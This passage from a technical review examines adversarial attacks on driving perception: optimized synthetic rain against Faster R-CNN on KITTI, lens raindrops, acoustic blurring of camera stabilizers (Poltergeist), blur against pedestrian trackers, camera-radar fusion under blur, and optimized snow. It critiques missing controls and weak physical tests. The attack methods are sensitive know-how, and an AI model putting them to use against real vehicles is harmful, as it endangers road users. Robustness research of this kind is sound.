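| Share of pixels that become drops | 0.005 | 98.6% | 0.001 | 81.5% |
| Length of the shift | 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.01 | 85.4% |
| Largest weight | 0.3 | 98.6% | 0.05 | 82.3% |

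When the weights are capped at 0.05, a single copy of a dot brightens a pixel by at most 13 steps out of 255. Rain this faint hides almost nothing, yet the attack still fooled the classifier on more than four in five images. Reducing the shift to 0.01, a twentieth of the usual length, also made little difference, although the streaks shrank almost to dots and hardly resembled falling rain. The attack doesn't seem to need streaks that block the view.

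The attack is therefore better described as structured noise that looks like rain. Zhai and colleagues come close to this description when they place their method between attacks that add noise and attacks that don't. They also acknowledge that they left out environmental lighting and the way drops reflect and refract light. They don't include a version in which all the drops have the same brightness, which would be the counterpart of uniform haze in *AdvHaze*. Uniform haze hardly ever fooled a classifier, and nobody knows whether uniform rain would do better.

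### Attacking the detector's proposals

An attacker must choose which of a detector's outputs to disturb. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. First, a region proposal network marks rectangles that probably contain an object, giving each one a confidence score and four corrections to its position and size. The second stage classifies the objects and refines the boxes. If the first stage proposes no rectangle around a pedestrian, the second stage cannot classify the pedestrian.

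Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, designed a noise attack on the first stage, usually abbreviated to RAP. It selects the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and have a confidence above 0.4. It then changes the image to minimize

$$\sum_j z_j \log s_j + \sum_j z_j\left[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta y_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta w_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\right],$$

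where $z_j$ is 1 for a selected proposal and 0 for any other, and $s_j$ is its confidence. The first sum falls as the confidences fall. A proposal with a confidence of 0.9 contributes −0.11 to it, and one with 0.5 contributes −0.69. The second sum pulls the corrections of position, width and height toward $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set at 100,000, an absurdly large value. The attack stops when no selected proposals remain, after 210 iterations, or when the noise reaches a limit on distortion. At that limit, the root-mean-square change is about 8 steps out of 255.

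Lowering the confidence hides objects. Disturbing the corrections leaves a box in the wrong place or of the wrong size, which counts as both a missed object and a false positive under the scoring rules. With $\tau$ at 100,000, the gradient of the second sum should be far larger than that of the first, so RAP may mostly misplace boxes with the published settings, unless the code rescales the two terms. mAP doesn't distinguish a pedestrian with a badly fitting box from one with no box, although these are different failures for a car.

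Zhai and colleagues combined their rain with RAP and used its default parameters. Their general objective for detectors is

$$\min_{N,\theta,K}\;\sum_j L_j\bigl(X'(N,\theta,K),\,\mathcal{T}'_j\bigr),$$

within the same limits on the rain as before. $N$ stands for the dots, $\theta$ for the shift and $K$ for all the kernels. Each $\mathcal{T}'_j$ is a set of false targets of one type, such as wrong labels, wrong confidences or wrong boxes, and $L_j$ measures how far the detector's output is from them. The attack minimizes this loss because it is steering the detector toward particular wrong answers, whereas the classifier attack maximizes the distance from the right one. RAP can change any pixel a little, while the rain version can change only pixels that lie on a streak, but can change them a lot.

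### Results on KITTI and COCO

The experiment used 7,480 KITTI images and five versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, the networks that extract image features before the detector predicts boxes. The attack optimized the rain only against the VGG-16 version, so the other columns show transfer attacks. Scores are mAP.

| Images | VGG-16 (attacked) | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
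|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.6 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| RAP noise | 8.7 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 23.9 |
| Optimized rain | 5.6 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 18.2 |

The attacked detector lost 92% of its score, and the ResNet-152 version, which played no part in the optimization, lost 77%. The pattern was similar on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, where the attacked version fell from 43.8 to 2.2 and the ResNet-152 version from 56.8 to 19.7. Zhai and colleagues give no results by class, so we can't tell from the KITTI experiment whether pedestrians fared worse than cars. At a density of 0.005, about five drops start inside a pedestrian's box of 20 × 50 pixels and about 120 inside a car's box of 200 × 120. The optimizer therefore has far fewer drops to use on the pedestrian, and the detector also has far fewer pixels from which to recognize one.

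The rain beat RAP in every column of the table, but the two attacks weren't held to the same limit on pixel changes. Zhai and colleagues made their rain visible on purpose. If streaks brighten 5.5% of the pixels by 60 steps each, the root-mean-square change is 14 steps, well above RAP's limit of 8. The table therefore doesn't show that rain is more effective than noise for the same amount of change to the image.

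The transfer scores need more caution than the white-box ones. In Li and colleagues' test on COCO, RAP noise made for the VGG-16 version lowered the ResNet-152 version's mAP only from 54.5 to 45.0. Zhai and colleagues report a fall from 56.8 to 22.3 for what should be the same attack. Both papers used Faster R-CNN and an IoU of 0.7, and their white-box scores for RAP agree closely (3.1 and 3.3). The test images differed, but that is unlikely to explain why one loss was 17% and the other 61%. A difference in implementation or noise strength seems more likely. If that difference made RAP transfer unusually well in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, it may have done the same for the rain, which runs on top of RAP.

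Even at face value, these results show transfer only between similar detectors. All five use the same two-stage design with a region proposal network, the component that RAP attacks. The paper reports no tests on one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which have no separate proposal stage.

### The missing row for ordinary rain

The KITTI table has no row for unoptimized rain. Streaks across the whole picture would probably lower a detector's accuracy wherever they fell, so without that row one can't tell how much of the attacked detector's 69-point loss came from the optimization. Li and colleagues did test RAP against random noise, which lowered their detectors' scores by about one point at most, so nearly all of RAP's white-box effect came from the optimization. One can't assume the same for rain, because bright streaks are far more visible than faint noise.

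For classifiers, Zhai and colleagues did run the control, testing four models on 1,000 images with ordinary synthetic rain whose streaks covered the same area as the optimized ones. They had optimized the adversarial rain against Inception v3 only. The figures are the percentage of images each model got wrong.

| Classifier | Ordinary rain | Optimized rain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (attacked) | 45.5 | 98.6 | 53.1 |
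| Inception v4 | 43.2 | 54.3 | 11.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 8.5 |
| Xception | 44.0 | 62.5 | 18.5 |

On the attacked model, the optimizer more than doubled the errors. On the other three, between 70% and 83% of the errors would probably have occurred in ordinary rain too. Without the control, a reader would see a transfer success rate of 54.3% on Inception v4 and conclude that optimized rain transfers fairly well. In fact the optimization added about 11 points. (Equal area doesn't guarantee equal brightness either, so part of the remaining difference could come from brighter streaks.)

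The white-box effect on KITTI would still be large after a similar correction. If ordinary streaks alone lowered the attacked detector's mAP from 74.6 to 45, the optimizer would account for another 39 points. The correction might leave little of the transfer effect. If ordinary rain lowered the ResNet-152 version's mAP from 78.4 to 30, the optimization would account for only 12 of the 60 points lost.

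Other experiments suggest that ordinary rain does less harm than that. No detector that Halder and colleagues tested on KITTI lost more than 30% of its mAP, even in their heaviest rain. In *RainPGD*, Akbar and Siddiqui (2025) used streaks closer to Zhai and colleagues'. They optimized an adversarial patch, a small square pasted into the picture, and used random rain only as the setting. But they also tested a ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO images with rain but no patch. The streaks covered roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of the pixels, compared with Zhai and colleagues' 0.5%.

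This random rain lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.75 from 0.318 to 0.232, a loss of 27%. The stricter average over IoU thresholds fell by 26% for both small and large objects, so random streaks did not affect small objects more. The loss would have been larger if all the test images had received rain, but only about 70% did. Still, Zhai and colleagues' optimized rain reduced the score of their ResNet-50 version by 59% in a transfer attack on COCO.

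Optimization therefore probably caused most of the damage to the attacked KITTI detector. How much it contributed to the transfers is unclear, because the detection experiments suggest a large share and the classifier control suggests a small one. A simple control that could settle the question would move the optimized streaks in each KITTI image to random places while keeping their number, direction and brightness. If the mAP stayed low, the amount of rain would be responsible, but if it recovered, the cause would be the arrangement of the streaks.

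### Students and a watering can

To check that their rain looked real, Zhai and colleagues asked 30 students to rate 60 images on a five-point scale. Ten images came from the attack and ten from each of five other collections of synthetic rain, including Halder and colleagues'. The optimized rain and Halder's scored similarly high, and the other four collections scored lower. Comparing examples directly, Zhai and colleagues concede that Halder's rain looks somewhat more realistic than theirs.

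The study had no photographs of real rain, so it shows only that the optimized rain looks about as good as the best synthetic rain of the time. In Halder and colleagues' survey, photographs of real rain scored well above their synthetic rain. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* that the rain and haze in earlier attacks such as this one often look unnatural, either because the weather model is too simple or because the attack put strength before realism. People also can't judge by eye whether 2,300 streaks have a physically possible pattern of brightness, so rain that looks real may still be physically impossible.

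Zhai and colleagues also tested the attack with real water. They photographed an object, computed the optimized rain for the picture, and tried to reproduce it with a watering can held above the scene. They controlled the intensity with the amount of water and the direction with an electric fan. Faster R-CNN failed on both the computed and the real version.

The physical test is a demonstration with example pictures and has no success rate. The experimenters did not compare the guided watering with water poured at another rate or angle, which might have fooled the detector just as well. Most importantly, they could not reproduce the kernels, which hold nearly all of the attack's degrees of freedom, and they report that the physical rain did not look very similar to the optimized rain. The detector's failure in the physical test was therefore not caused by the pattern the optimizer had found.

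### Nobody controls the rain

An attacker can't control where natural rain falls, but Zhai and colleagues reply that the attack is meant to simulate possible kinds of rain, including the worst, so that developers can prepare for them. They later used the optimized rain to train networks that remove rain from images, which fits that purpose.

The reply is a good defence of optimizing weather in general, but it applies less well to this attack. If a detector fails whenever rain slants at 30 degrees, a developer would want to know, because wind can keep rain at that angle for an hour. But if the detector fails only when 2,300 drops each have a particular brightness, natural rain will almost never match the pattern. Even if it did, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record a completely different arrangement in the next one.

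The parts of the effect that don't depend on the drops' exact positions are therefore the most informative for road safety. They include the damage from ordinary rain and any damage that remains when the model or the arrangement of the drops changes. An attack that optimized only a shared direction, density and brightness would measure these parts directly and would probably give a much less dramatic number than 5.6.

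### Drops on the lens

Unlike falling drops, those on a lens or windscreen blur and distort whatever lies behind them and can stay in place from one frame to the next, so an arrangement that happens to cause errors can last. An attacker could also fake them. Several groups have optimized such drops, but tested them on image classifiers, not detectors.

In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) designed a pattern of drops for a translucent sticker that an attacker would put on the camera. (Zhai and colleagues also call their attack AdvRain.) The program places one drop at a time. It chooses promising regions with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier, then tries random positions within them and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. Each drop blurs the pixels beneath it and distorts them like a fisheye lens. Twenty drops need only 40 coordinates,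 so this search is far smaller than the one for falling rain.

Twenty simulated drops with a radius of 10 pixels lowered the accuracy of the classifier VGG-19 from 100% to 59% on the ImageNet classes tested, and 40 drops lowered it to 39%. When Guesmi and colleagues compared arrangements of drops, a random one lowered accuracy by 3%, a poorly chosen one by 23%, and the optimized one by 60%. The KITTI table lacks this kind of control, although a single random arrangement is a weak basis for comparison. Accuracy also varied widely between classes. With 20 drops, it was 82% for parrots but 22% for Walker hounds, because ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog and the classifier easily confuses them. A driving detector that needs only the class "person" wouldn't have that problem.

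Guesmi and colleagues compare their method with *fakeWeather* (2022), which lays fixed masks of rain, snow or hail over the picture to imitate a dirty lens. The masks are the same for every model, so this isn't strictly optimized weather. The original test used images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

Liu and colleagues come closer to driving because two of their three datasets consist of traffic signs. They first sprayed real water drops on a pane of glass in front of a camera, showed clean images on a screen behind it, and moved the glass around for five seconds per image. They counted a success if the classifier got at least one video frame wrong. This happened for 54% of the Chinese signs, 59% of the German signs and 92% of a set of everyday images. Picking the worst of many random arrangements is a crude kind of optimization that needs no gradients, and it gives higher rates than the error on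 a typical frame.

For the digital version, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,119 pairs of pictures with and without real drops. The network turns a clean image and a list of 64 numbers into an image with drops, and the attack optimizes the 64 numbers. Retraining the sign classifiers on these images cut the success rate of real drops from 54% to 27% for Chinese signs and from 59% to 37% for German ones. Accuracy on clean signs rose slightly in both cases. Training on generated drops therefore helped the classifiers resist real ones, but nobody has shown the same for optimized falling rain and driving detectors.

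### Later work on optimized rain

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the KITTI experiment with falling rain, either with a control or on a newer detector. Researchers have applied the idea to other tasks. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) optimizes falling snow, rain, sparks and fog against models that estimate motion between two video frames, and snow harmed all of them. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) attacks vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. It first applies a few global settings for the overall effect of rain, then optimizes the lighting change and the appearance of drops at several scales. This approach is closer to the small set of shared settings that a driving test would need. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and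 colleagues attack driving detectors, but they use water mist and smoke, and the detectors use lidar instead of a camera.

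## Camera blur as an attack on driving detectors

An attacker can't choose the angle at which rain falls, but may be able to blur a car's camera by using sound to disturb its image stabilization. *Poltergeist* (2021) searched for the blur that would best fool five object detectors, then used sound to blur a real camera in a moving car. By comparison, the only physical test of the optimized rain on KITTI used a watering can.

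### Averaging along a path

A camera collects light for as long as its shutter is open. If the picture shifts across the sensor during that time, each pixel receives light from several points of the scene in turn and records their average. In a slightly simplified form, the blur model in *Poltergeist* is

$$B(i,j) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} X(i+u_k,\; j+v_k).$$

$X$ is the sharp image, $B$ is the blurred one, and $(u_k, v_k)$ is the image's shift at moment $k$ of the exposure. The optimized rain also consisted of shifted copies, but only of bright dots, and the attacker could set each copy's weight. Here the whole image shifts and all the copies have the same weight, so the attacker can choose only the path of the shift.

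In linear blur, every pixel shifts the same distance in the same direction. In rotational blur, the camera turns about its viewing axis, and pixels farther from the centre of the picture move along longer arcs. When the camera turns 2 degrees, a pixel 400 pixels from the centre moves 14 pixels, while one 50 pixels from the centre moves less than 2. In radial blur, the camera moves toward or away from the scene, and pixels move along straight lines through the centre. Those near the edge again move furthest.

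Defocus blurs an image even when nothing moves, because the lens spreads each point of light over a small disc. Each pixel then averages its neighbours in every direction, which softens all edges, including the line of a car's roof that horizontal motion blur would leave sharp.

### A pedestrian 10 pixels wide

This example uses the dark coat (brightness 50) and the wall (brightness 130) from the fog example, without the fog. The pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, and a car as dark as the coat is 200 pixels wide. A horizontal blur of 15 pixels replaces each pixel with the average of 15 neighbours in its row.

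| | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| True width | 10 pixels | 200 pixels |
| Width of the smear | 24 pixels | 214 pixels |
| Greatest contrast with the wall (80 before the blur) | 53 | 80 |
| Width that keeps its full contrast | 0 pixels | 186 pixels |
| IoU of a box drawn around the smear | 0.42 | 0.93 |

At most 10 of the 15 averaged pixels can belong to the pedestrian, so the darkest value left is (10 × 50 + 5 × 130)/15 = 77. The car blurs only at its edges. Even if a detector drew a box around the pedestrian's smear, the box would fall below KITTI's overlap threshold of 0.5 for pedestrians, while the car's box would easily pass its threshold of 0.7.

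The blur leaves a grey bar where the pedestrian stood but removes the details that distinguish a person from a post. If each leg is 4 pixels wide and the gap between them is 2, the gap disappears. Blur also adds to the effects of fog. In the earlier example, fog left 24 steps of contrast at 60 metres, and this blur would reduce them to 16 or fewer.

The direction of the blur also matters. A vertical blur of 15 pixels would leave 11 of the pedestrian's 25 rows at full contrast and keep the gap between the legs visible, so an attacker who can choose the direction can do more harm with the same amount of blur.

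### Correcting for movement that never happened

A stabilizer measures the camera's movement with a small motion sensor and shifts the lens, the image sensor or the digital picture the opposite way. Some sounds make the motion sensor register movement while the camera is still. The stabilizer then corrects for this false movement, which blurs the picture.

The attack in *Poltergeist* has four settings: the false acceleration sideways, vertically and forward, and the false rate of rotation about the viewing axis. The model leaves out tilting up or down and turning left or right, because these would bring in parts of the scene that lie outside the picture. For a false sideways acceleration $a$, the length of the blur in pixels is

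$$L = \frac{f a T^2}{2u},$$

where $T$ is the exposure time, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $u$ the distance to the scene. The model uses one $u$ for the whole picture, so a nearby car and a distant pedestrian blur by the same number of pixels. That suits a stabilizer that shifts the entire picture at once. If the camera itself slid sideways, the nearby car would blur far more than the pedestrian.

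This is a score-based attack, so the attacker needs only the detector's boxes and confidence values. To hide an object, the search minimizes

$$c_1\, S_{\text{box}}\, S_{\text{class}} + c_2\, \|\Delta\|.$$

$S_{\text{box}}$ is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, $S_{\text{class}}$ is its confidence in the class, and $\Delta$ is the change in the image. The object disappears from the output when the product of the two confidences falls below the detector's threshold. The second term favours weaker blur, and the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance the two terms. To create an object, the attack searches for a high-confidence box that overlaps the existing ones as little as possible. To change an object's class, it searches for a high-confidence box of another class that overlaps the original as much as possible.

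The attack uses Bayesian optimization to search for blur settings. The program runs the detector on images blurred with some combinations of settings, then fits a statistical model that predicts the result of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. It next tries a combination that looks promising or very uncertain, updates the model and repeats. This is practical because there are only four settings.

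### Simulated attacks on BDD100K and KITTI

For the simulated tests, the researchers drew 200 images at random from each dataset. Four of the five detectors were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The fifth, YOLO 3D, comes from Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The table gives success rates in per cent, with BDD100K before the slash and KITTI after it.

| Detector | Hide | Create any object | Create a chosen class | Alter to any class | Alter to a chosen class |
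|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO V3 | 100 / 100 | 69.5 / 80.0 | 16.6 / 19.7 | 91.8 / 98.7 | 23.7 / 19.8 |
| YOLO V4 | 100 / 100 | 93.0 / 91.5 | 34.3 / 31.6 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 32.3 / 28.3 |
| YOLO V5 | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 96.5 | 37.7 / 39.8 | 99.6 / 99.3 | 34.1 / 32.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 / 100 | 97.4 / 97.9 | 37.9 / 40.9 | 98.0 / 99.4 | 20.5 / 30.6 |
| Apollo | 100 / 100 | 91.2 / 96.0 | 40.2 / 46.2 | 67.0 / 73.1 | 16.6 / 18.3 |

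The 100% success rate for hiding objects doesn't show how much blur each object needed, and enough blur will hide anything. By the pixel arithmetic, a pedestrian should need far less blur than a car, but the rate is the same for both. The results also don't include a comparison with random blur of the same strength, so readers can't tell how often the search was necessary.

Creating and altering objects are better tests of the optimizer, because heavy blur alone is unlikely to produce a confident "bus" detection on an empty road. Success depended strongly on the class. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the attack created a false person detection in 88.7% of images but a false stop sign in only 16.5%. A falsely detected pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily.

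Apollo was the hardest detector to alter, but it may not be more robust. It reports few kinds of object, so the attack had fewer wrong labels to aim for than with the COCO detectors, which can also mistake a car for a boat or a bottle.

The researchers also compared the attack's success rates across subsets of the BDD100K images, using Faster R-CNN. The rates differed little between clear, cloudy and rainy scenes, or between city streets and motorways. Creating and altering worked slightly less well at night.

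### A phone in a moving car

The physical test used a smartphone with image stabilization as the camera in a car driving through a city at 20–30 km/h. In each of four places, the researchers computed blur settings from a clear picture, used sound to produce the blur, and recorded a five-second video for each of the three aims. This gave 12 videos of 150 frames each. Faster R-CNN then processed the frames, and the rates below are shares of frames.

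| Place | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| Crossroads | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |

At that speed, a car covers 28 to 42 metres in five seconds, so the view changed considerably after the researchers computed the settings. Hiding objects still worked almost as well, but creating and altering them was much less reliable, as one would expect of attacks that depend on the details of one picture.

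Frames from one video are nearly identical, so this amounts to four trials of each aim, not 600, and only one of them hid a pedestrian. The sound source was also inside the car, close to the phone. *Poltergeist* acknowledges that nobody had tested the attack on a vehicle's built-in camera and that it was unclear which products were at risk. Its simulation assumes a perfect stabilizer.

The follow-up, *TPatch*, uses a printed patch that is harmless until sound blurs the camera's image, so an attacker can choose when it takes effect. However, much of the effect comes from the patch, whereas the earlier attack used blur alone. The paper tests the attack on YOLO V3, YOLO V5 and Faster R-CNN.

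### Optimized and ordinary motion blur

The closest available comparison with ordinary blur is for image classifiers rather than driving detectors. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) used gradients to optimize motion blur, moving the main object and the background separately. Their blur fooled Inception v3 on 65.6% of images, compared with 34.7% for Gaussian blur, which softens the picture evenly in all directions, and 30.0% for defocus blur.

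Guo and colleagues set all three blurs to a size of 15, but size isn't defined the same way for all of them. For defocus it is the size of the disc in pixels, while for the optimized blur it is the number of shifted copies, which could spread over up to 40% of the picture's width. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra spread.

A second experiment used 70 cars in a driving simulator and restricted the blur to movements that a camera could make. When the blur was added to the images digitally, it fooled Inception v3 on 97.6% of them and three other classifiers on 83–90%. When the simulated camera instead took the pictures while moving along the computed path, the rate was still 85.3% for Inception v3 but only 10–15% for the others. Optimized camera movement can therefore still fool the model it was made for in a realistic test, but it transfers much less to other models.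 *Poltergeist* reports no transfer results between detectors.

### How weather blurs a picture

Weather also blurs images, but usually in other ways. Drops on a windscreen blur them in patches, and fog softens distant outlines. Dark clouds can lead the camera to use a longer exposure, which increases motion blur from driving.

The car's own motion usually causes little blur in the objects that the acoustic attack harms most. At 20 metres a second, a car advances 20 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. This smears a parked car 10 metres ahead and 400 pixels from the centre of the image by about 8 pixels, but a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and 100 pixels from the centre by only a third of a pixel. An acoustic attack that misleads the camera's stabilizer can smear both by 15 pixels.

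Gusts of wind and potholes resemble the attack more closely, because they can shake the whole picture at once. But they are brief and their direction is random, while an attacker can choose the direction that suits the scene and hold the blur for seconds. The success rates in *Poltergeist* therefore apply to tampering and are weak evidence about the effects of storms. A test of natural blur would have to limit its search to camera movements that wind, road and traffic can produce. General benchmarks of image corruption include fixed blur, which involves no search.

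### Cameras without a stabilizer

Sound can disrupt even an ordinary webcam with no dedicated stabilizer. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used such a webcam to film 100 COCO photographs on a monitor, then ran YOLOv11 on the recordings. Sound shook the camera itself, probably through its light autofocus lens. At the most harmful tones, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%.

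The researchers chose tones that visibly disturbed the picture and did not use YOLOv11's errors to guide the choice. This may be one reason the loss is so much smaller than in *Poltergeist*, though the camera, detector and measure also differ.

The detection rate probably understates the harm. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define it as the share of YOLOv11's detections that have a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object that the detector misses altogether is not counted. Their examples include bowls and a cup that vanished from the output, and a traffic light that the detector labelled as a person. The test was also undemanding in other ways, because it used still pictures on a screen rather than driving footage and did not try the attack from a distance.

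### Losing track of people

Cars also need to follow each pedestrian across frames to predict where that person is going. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized blur against five trackers that carry a list of numbers for each person from one frame to the next. Their white-box attack searches for blur that makes a person's numbers as different as possible from those in the previous frame. They simulated the blur and used videos from MOT17 and MOT20, which show pedestrians in public places instead of views from a car.

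The simulated camera swings back and forth in a straight line, and the attack sets the width and height of the swing and its starting point. Like a pendulum, the camera moves slowest at the ends, spending about 29% of the exposure in the outermost tenth of its range. A person therefore appears as two ghostly outlines instead of an even smear. Gaussian blur and defocus don't produce this double outline.

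The scores below are HOTA scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine how well a tracker finds people with how well it tells them apart.

| Tracker | MOT17, clear | MOT17, blurred | MOT20, clear | MOT20, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 36.2 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 62.3 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 52.3 | 64.3 | 57.7 |

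MOTR on the crowded MOT20 videos is the clearest case of a tracker that still finds people but mixes up their identities. Its detection score fell from 40.6 to 34.1, while its score for keeping identities fell from 75.9 to 39.7. In one example, MOTR had still not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the blur. The two scores fell by more similar amounts for the other trackers.

It is uncertain how much the optimization contributed. On a sample of MOT17, MOTR's HOTA fell from 52.0 to 49.5 after five steps of the search and to 39.9 after 100. But the swing starts at its smallest size, so the later steps may have lowered the score simply by making the blur stronger. Testing a random swing of the same size would have shown how much the optimization added.

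The simulation also builds each blurred frame from only ten shifted copies. The swing can be at most 3% of the picture's width, or about 50 pixels each way in high-definition video. At that limit, neighbouring copies would be more than ten pixels apart on average, and a narrow pedestrian would appear as a row of separate faint copies instead of the continuous streak a real camera would record.

### Deblurring and other defences

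*Poltergeist* proposes several defences but does not test them: shielding the motion sensor from sound, filtering its signal, sharpening the picture, improving the detector, and adding lidar or radar.

Guo and colleagues tested sharpening, again with image classifiers. DeblurGANv2, a neural network that removes blur, usually cut the success rate of ordinary motion blur by more than half when the blur consisted of 15 to 35 shifted copies of the image. It was always less effective against optimized blur, and its benefit shrank as the number of copies grew. Optimized blur was also made of shifted copies, but the optimizer could choose their weights. An attacker who uses sound to disturb a stabilizer can't choose them, so the resulting blur may be easier to remove.

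Bouzidi and colleagues tried three simple defences: changing the colours, smoothing the image slightly and adding random noise. They tested these against a version of their attack that uses norm-bounded noise, not against the blur. Adding noise had a recovery fraction of 0.72 for CO-MOT but only 0.04 for MOTR. Smoothing is unlikely to help against the blur attack because the image is already blurred.

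Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues say that adversarial training is ineffective against acoustic attacks because the distortion arises before the image is digitized. They didn't test this, and the reasoning is weak. A detector receives the same pixels whether a camera or a program blurred them, so training on accurately simulated blur could well help.

### Radar and a blurred camera

Radar measures distance without a lens, so it ought to help when the camera fails. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on nuScenes, a set of real drives recorded with cameras, radar and lidar. They blurred the front camera's images and left the radar data intact for two detectors that combine camera and radar, RADIANT and CRN. They used a fixed type and strength of blur and did not tune it against either detector. The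 scores are mAP, which nuScenes bases on an object's position on the ground instead of box overlap.

| Blur of the front camera | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Gaussian, size 15 | 0.336 | 0.442 |
| Vertical motion, size 20 | 0.290 | 0.407 |
| Vertical motion, size 80 | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Horizontal motion, size 80 | 0.271 | 0.353 |
| Radial, strongest setting | 0.271 | 0.354 |
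| Gaussian, size 75 | 0.272 | 0.353 |

The bottom four rows suggest that the blur did more damage than a 25% loss implies. Very different blurs all produce almost exactly the same score. The cars in nuScenes have six cameras, and five of them stayed sharp. The most likely explanation is that both detectors missed nearly everything in the front view, and that the remaining score came from the other directions. If so, the radar made up for very little of what the blurred camera lost. Scores for the front view alone would confirm this, and testing a camera-only detector under the same blur would show whether the radar helped at all.

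Blur also made distance estimates less accurate. For one of three models that estimate depth from camera and radar data, vertical blur of size 20 raised the average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres.

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the way these systems combine their sensors. Typically, the detector first proposes objects from the camera image and then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. If blur hides a pedestrian from the camera, the system may discard the radar echo from that pedestrian as well. Another of their tests fits this explanation: deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP only from 0.575 to 0.559. (The clear score differs from the one in the blur test, so the two losses are only roughly comparable.)

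As a remedy, they suggest giving the camera less weight when its output conflicts with the radar's, but they haven't evaluated this. Because a conflict alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong, they also suggest comparing each sensor's output with a prediction from earlier frames. That could work for a brief disturbance, but a blur that lasts five seconds, as in the *Poltergeist* videos, would soon leave no recent sharp frames to predict from.

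## Snow and whole-scene weather found by search

Snow falls through a scene with depth, so one flake can cover a distant pedestrian while another disappears behind a nearby car. An attack that reproduces this effect needs a model of the whole scene, whereas acoustic blur shifts a picture as though the scene were flat. Researchers have drawn weather particles into existing video frames, set the weather in a driving simulator, and used an image generator to repaint everything around a car.

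### Snowflakes with a position in space

*Distracting Downpour* has the most careful renderer of these attacks, but it targets motion estimation, not detection or segmentation. The optical flow networks it attacks estimate how far each pixel has moved between two consecutive video frames. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn first tried the idea with snow alone in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022), then added rain, fog and flying sparks.

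The program needs the distance to every pixel and the camera's position in both frames. It scatters 3,000 flakes at random through the space the camera can see and gives each one a small picture of a flake, turned to a random angle. The nearer the flake, the larger the program draws it. It also softens flakes that are out of focus and fades out any flake that lies behind something:

$$V = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - D)}}.$$

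$V$ is the flake's visibility at a pixel, $d$ is the distance to the flake, and $D$ is the distance to the object the camera sees there. $V$ is close to 1 for a flake well in front of the object and close to 0 for one well behind it. The constant $k$ sets how abruptly $V$ changes between these values. The program uses $k = 250$ for the final image but $k = 30$ when computing gradients, because an abrupt change would leave the optimizer almost no gradient to follow.

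Each flake falls along a fixed path, and the program computes where it appears in the second frame, accounting for the camera's movement. Rain also uses 3,000 particles, each drawn as 20 fainter copies along its path. Fog consists of 60 large, soft clouds that stay still while the camera moves past.

Depth matters most for distant pedestrians because more snow lies between them and the camera. Suppose evenly scattered flakes hide 5% of a pedestrian 15 metres away. At 60 metres, four times as much snow is in the way, so the flakes hide $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. The free drop-by-drop rain in the KITTI experiment had no depth, so it would have covered both pedestrians equally.

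After placing the flakes at random, the attack adjusts each flake's position before and after its fall, its transparency and its colour. It minimizes

$$\text{AEE}(\check{f}, f^T) + \sum_{t=1}^{2} \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\|\delta_{t,j}\|^2}{d_{t,j}}.$$

The first term is the average distance, in pixels, between the motion $\check{f}$ that the network predicts and a target $f^T$, which here is zero motion. In the second term, $N$ is the number of flakes, $\delta_{t,j}$ is how far the attack has moved flake $j$ in frame $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Moving a distant flake adds a smaller penalty because the shift is smaller in the picture.

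Each flake has eight adjustable numbers, which set its three coordinates in each frame, its transparency and its colour. The whole snowfall has 24,000, which gives it about as much freedom as the optimized rain on KITTI had. But the penalty keeps the flakes near their random starting points, and the depth model stops them from showing through cars or walls.

### How much the optimizer adds to random snow

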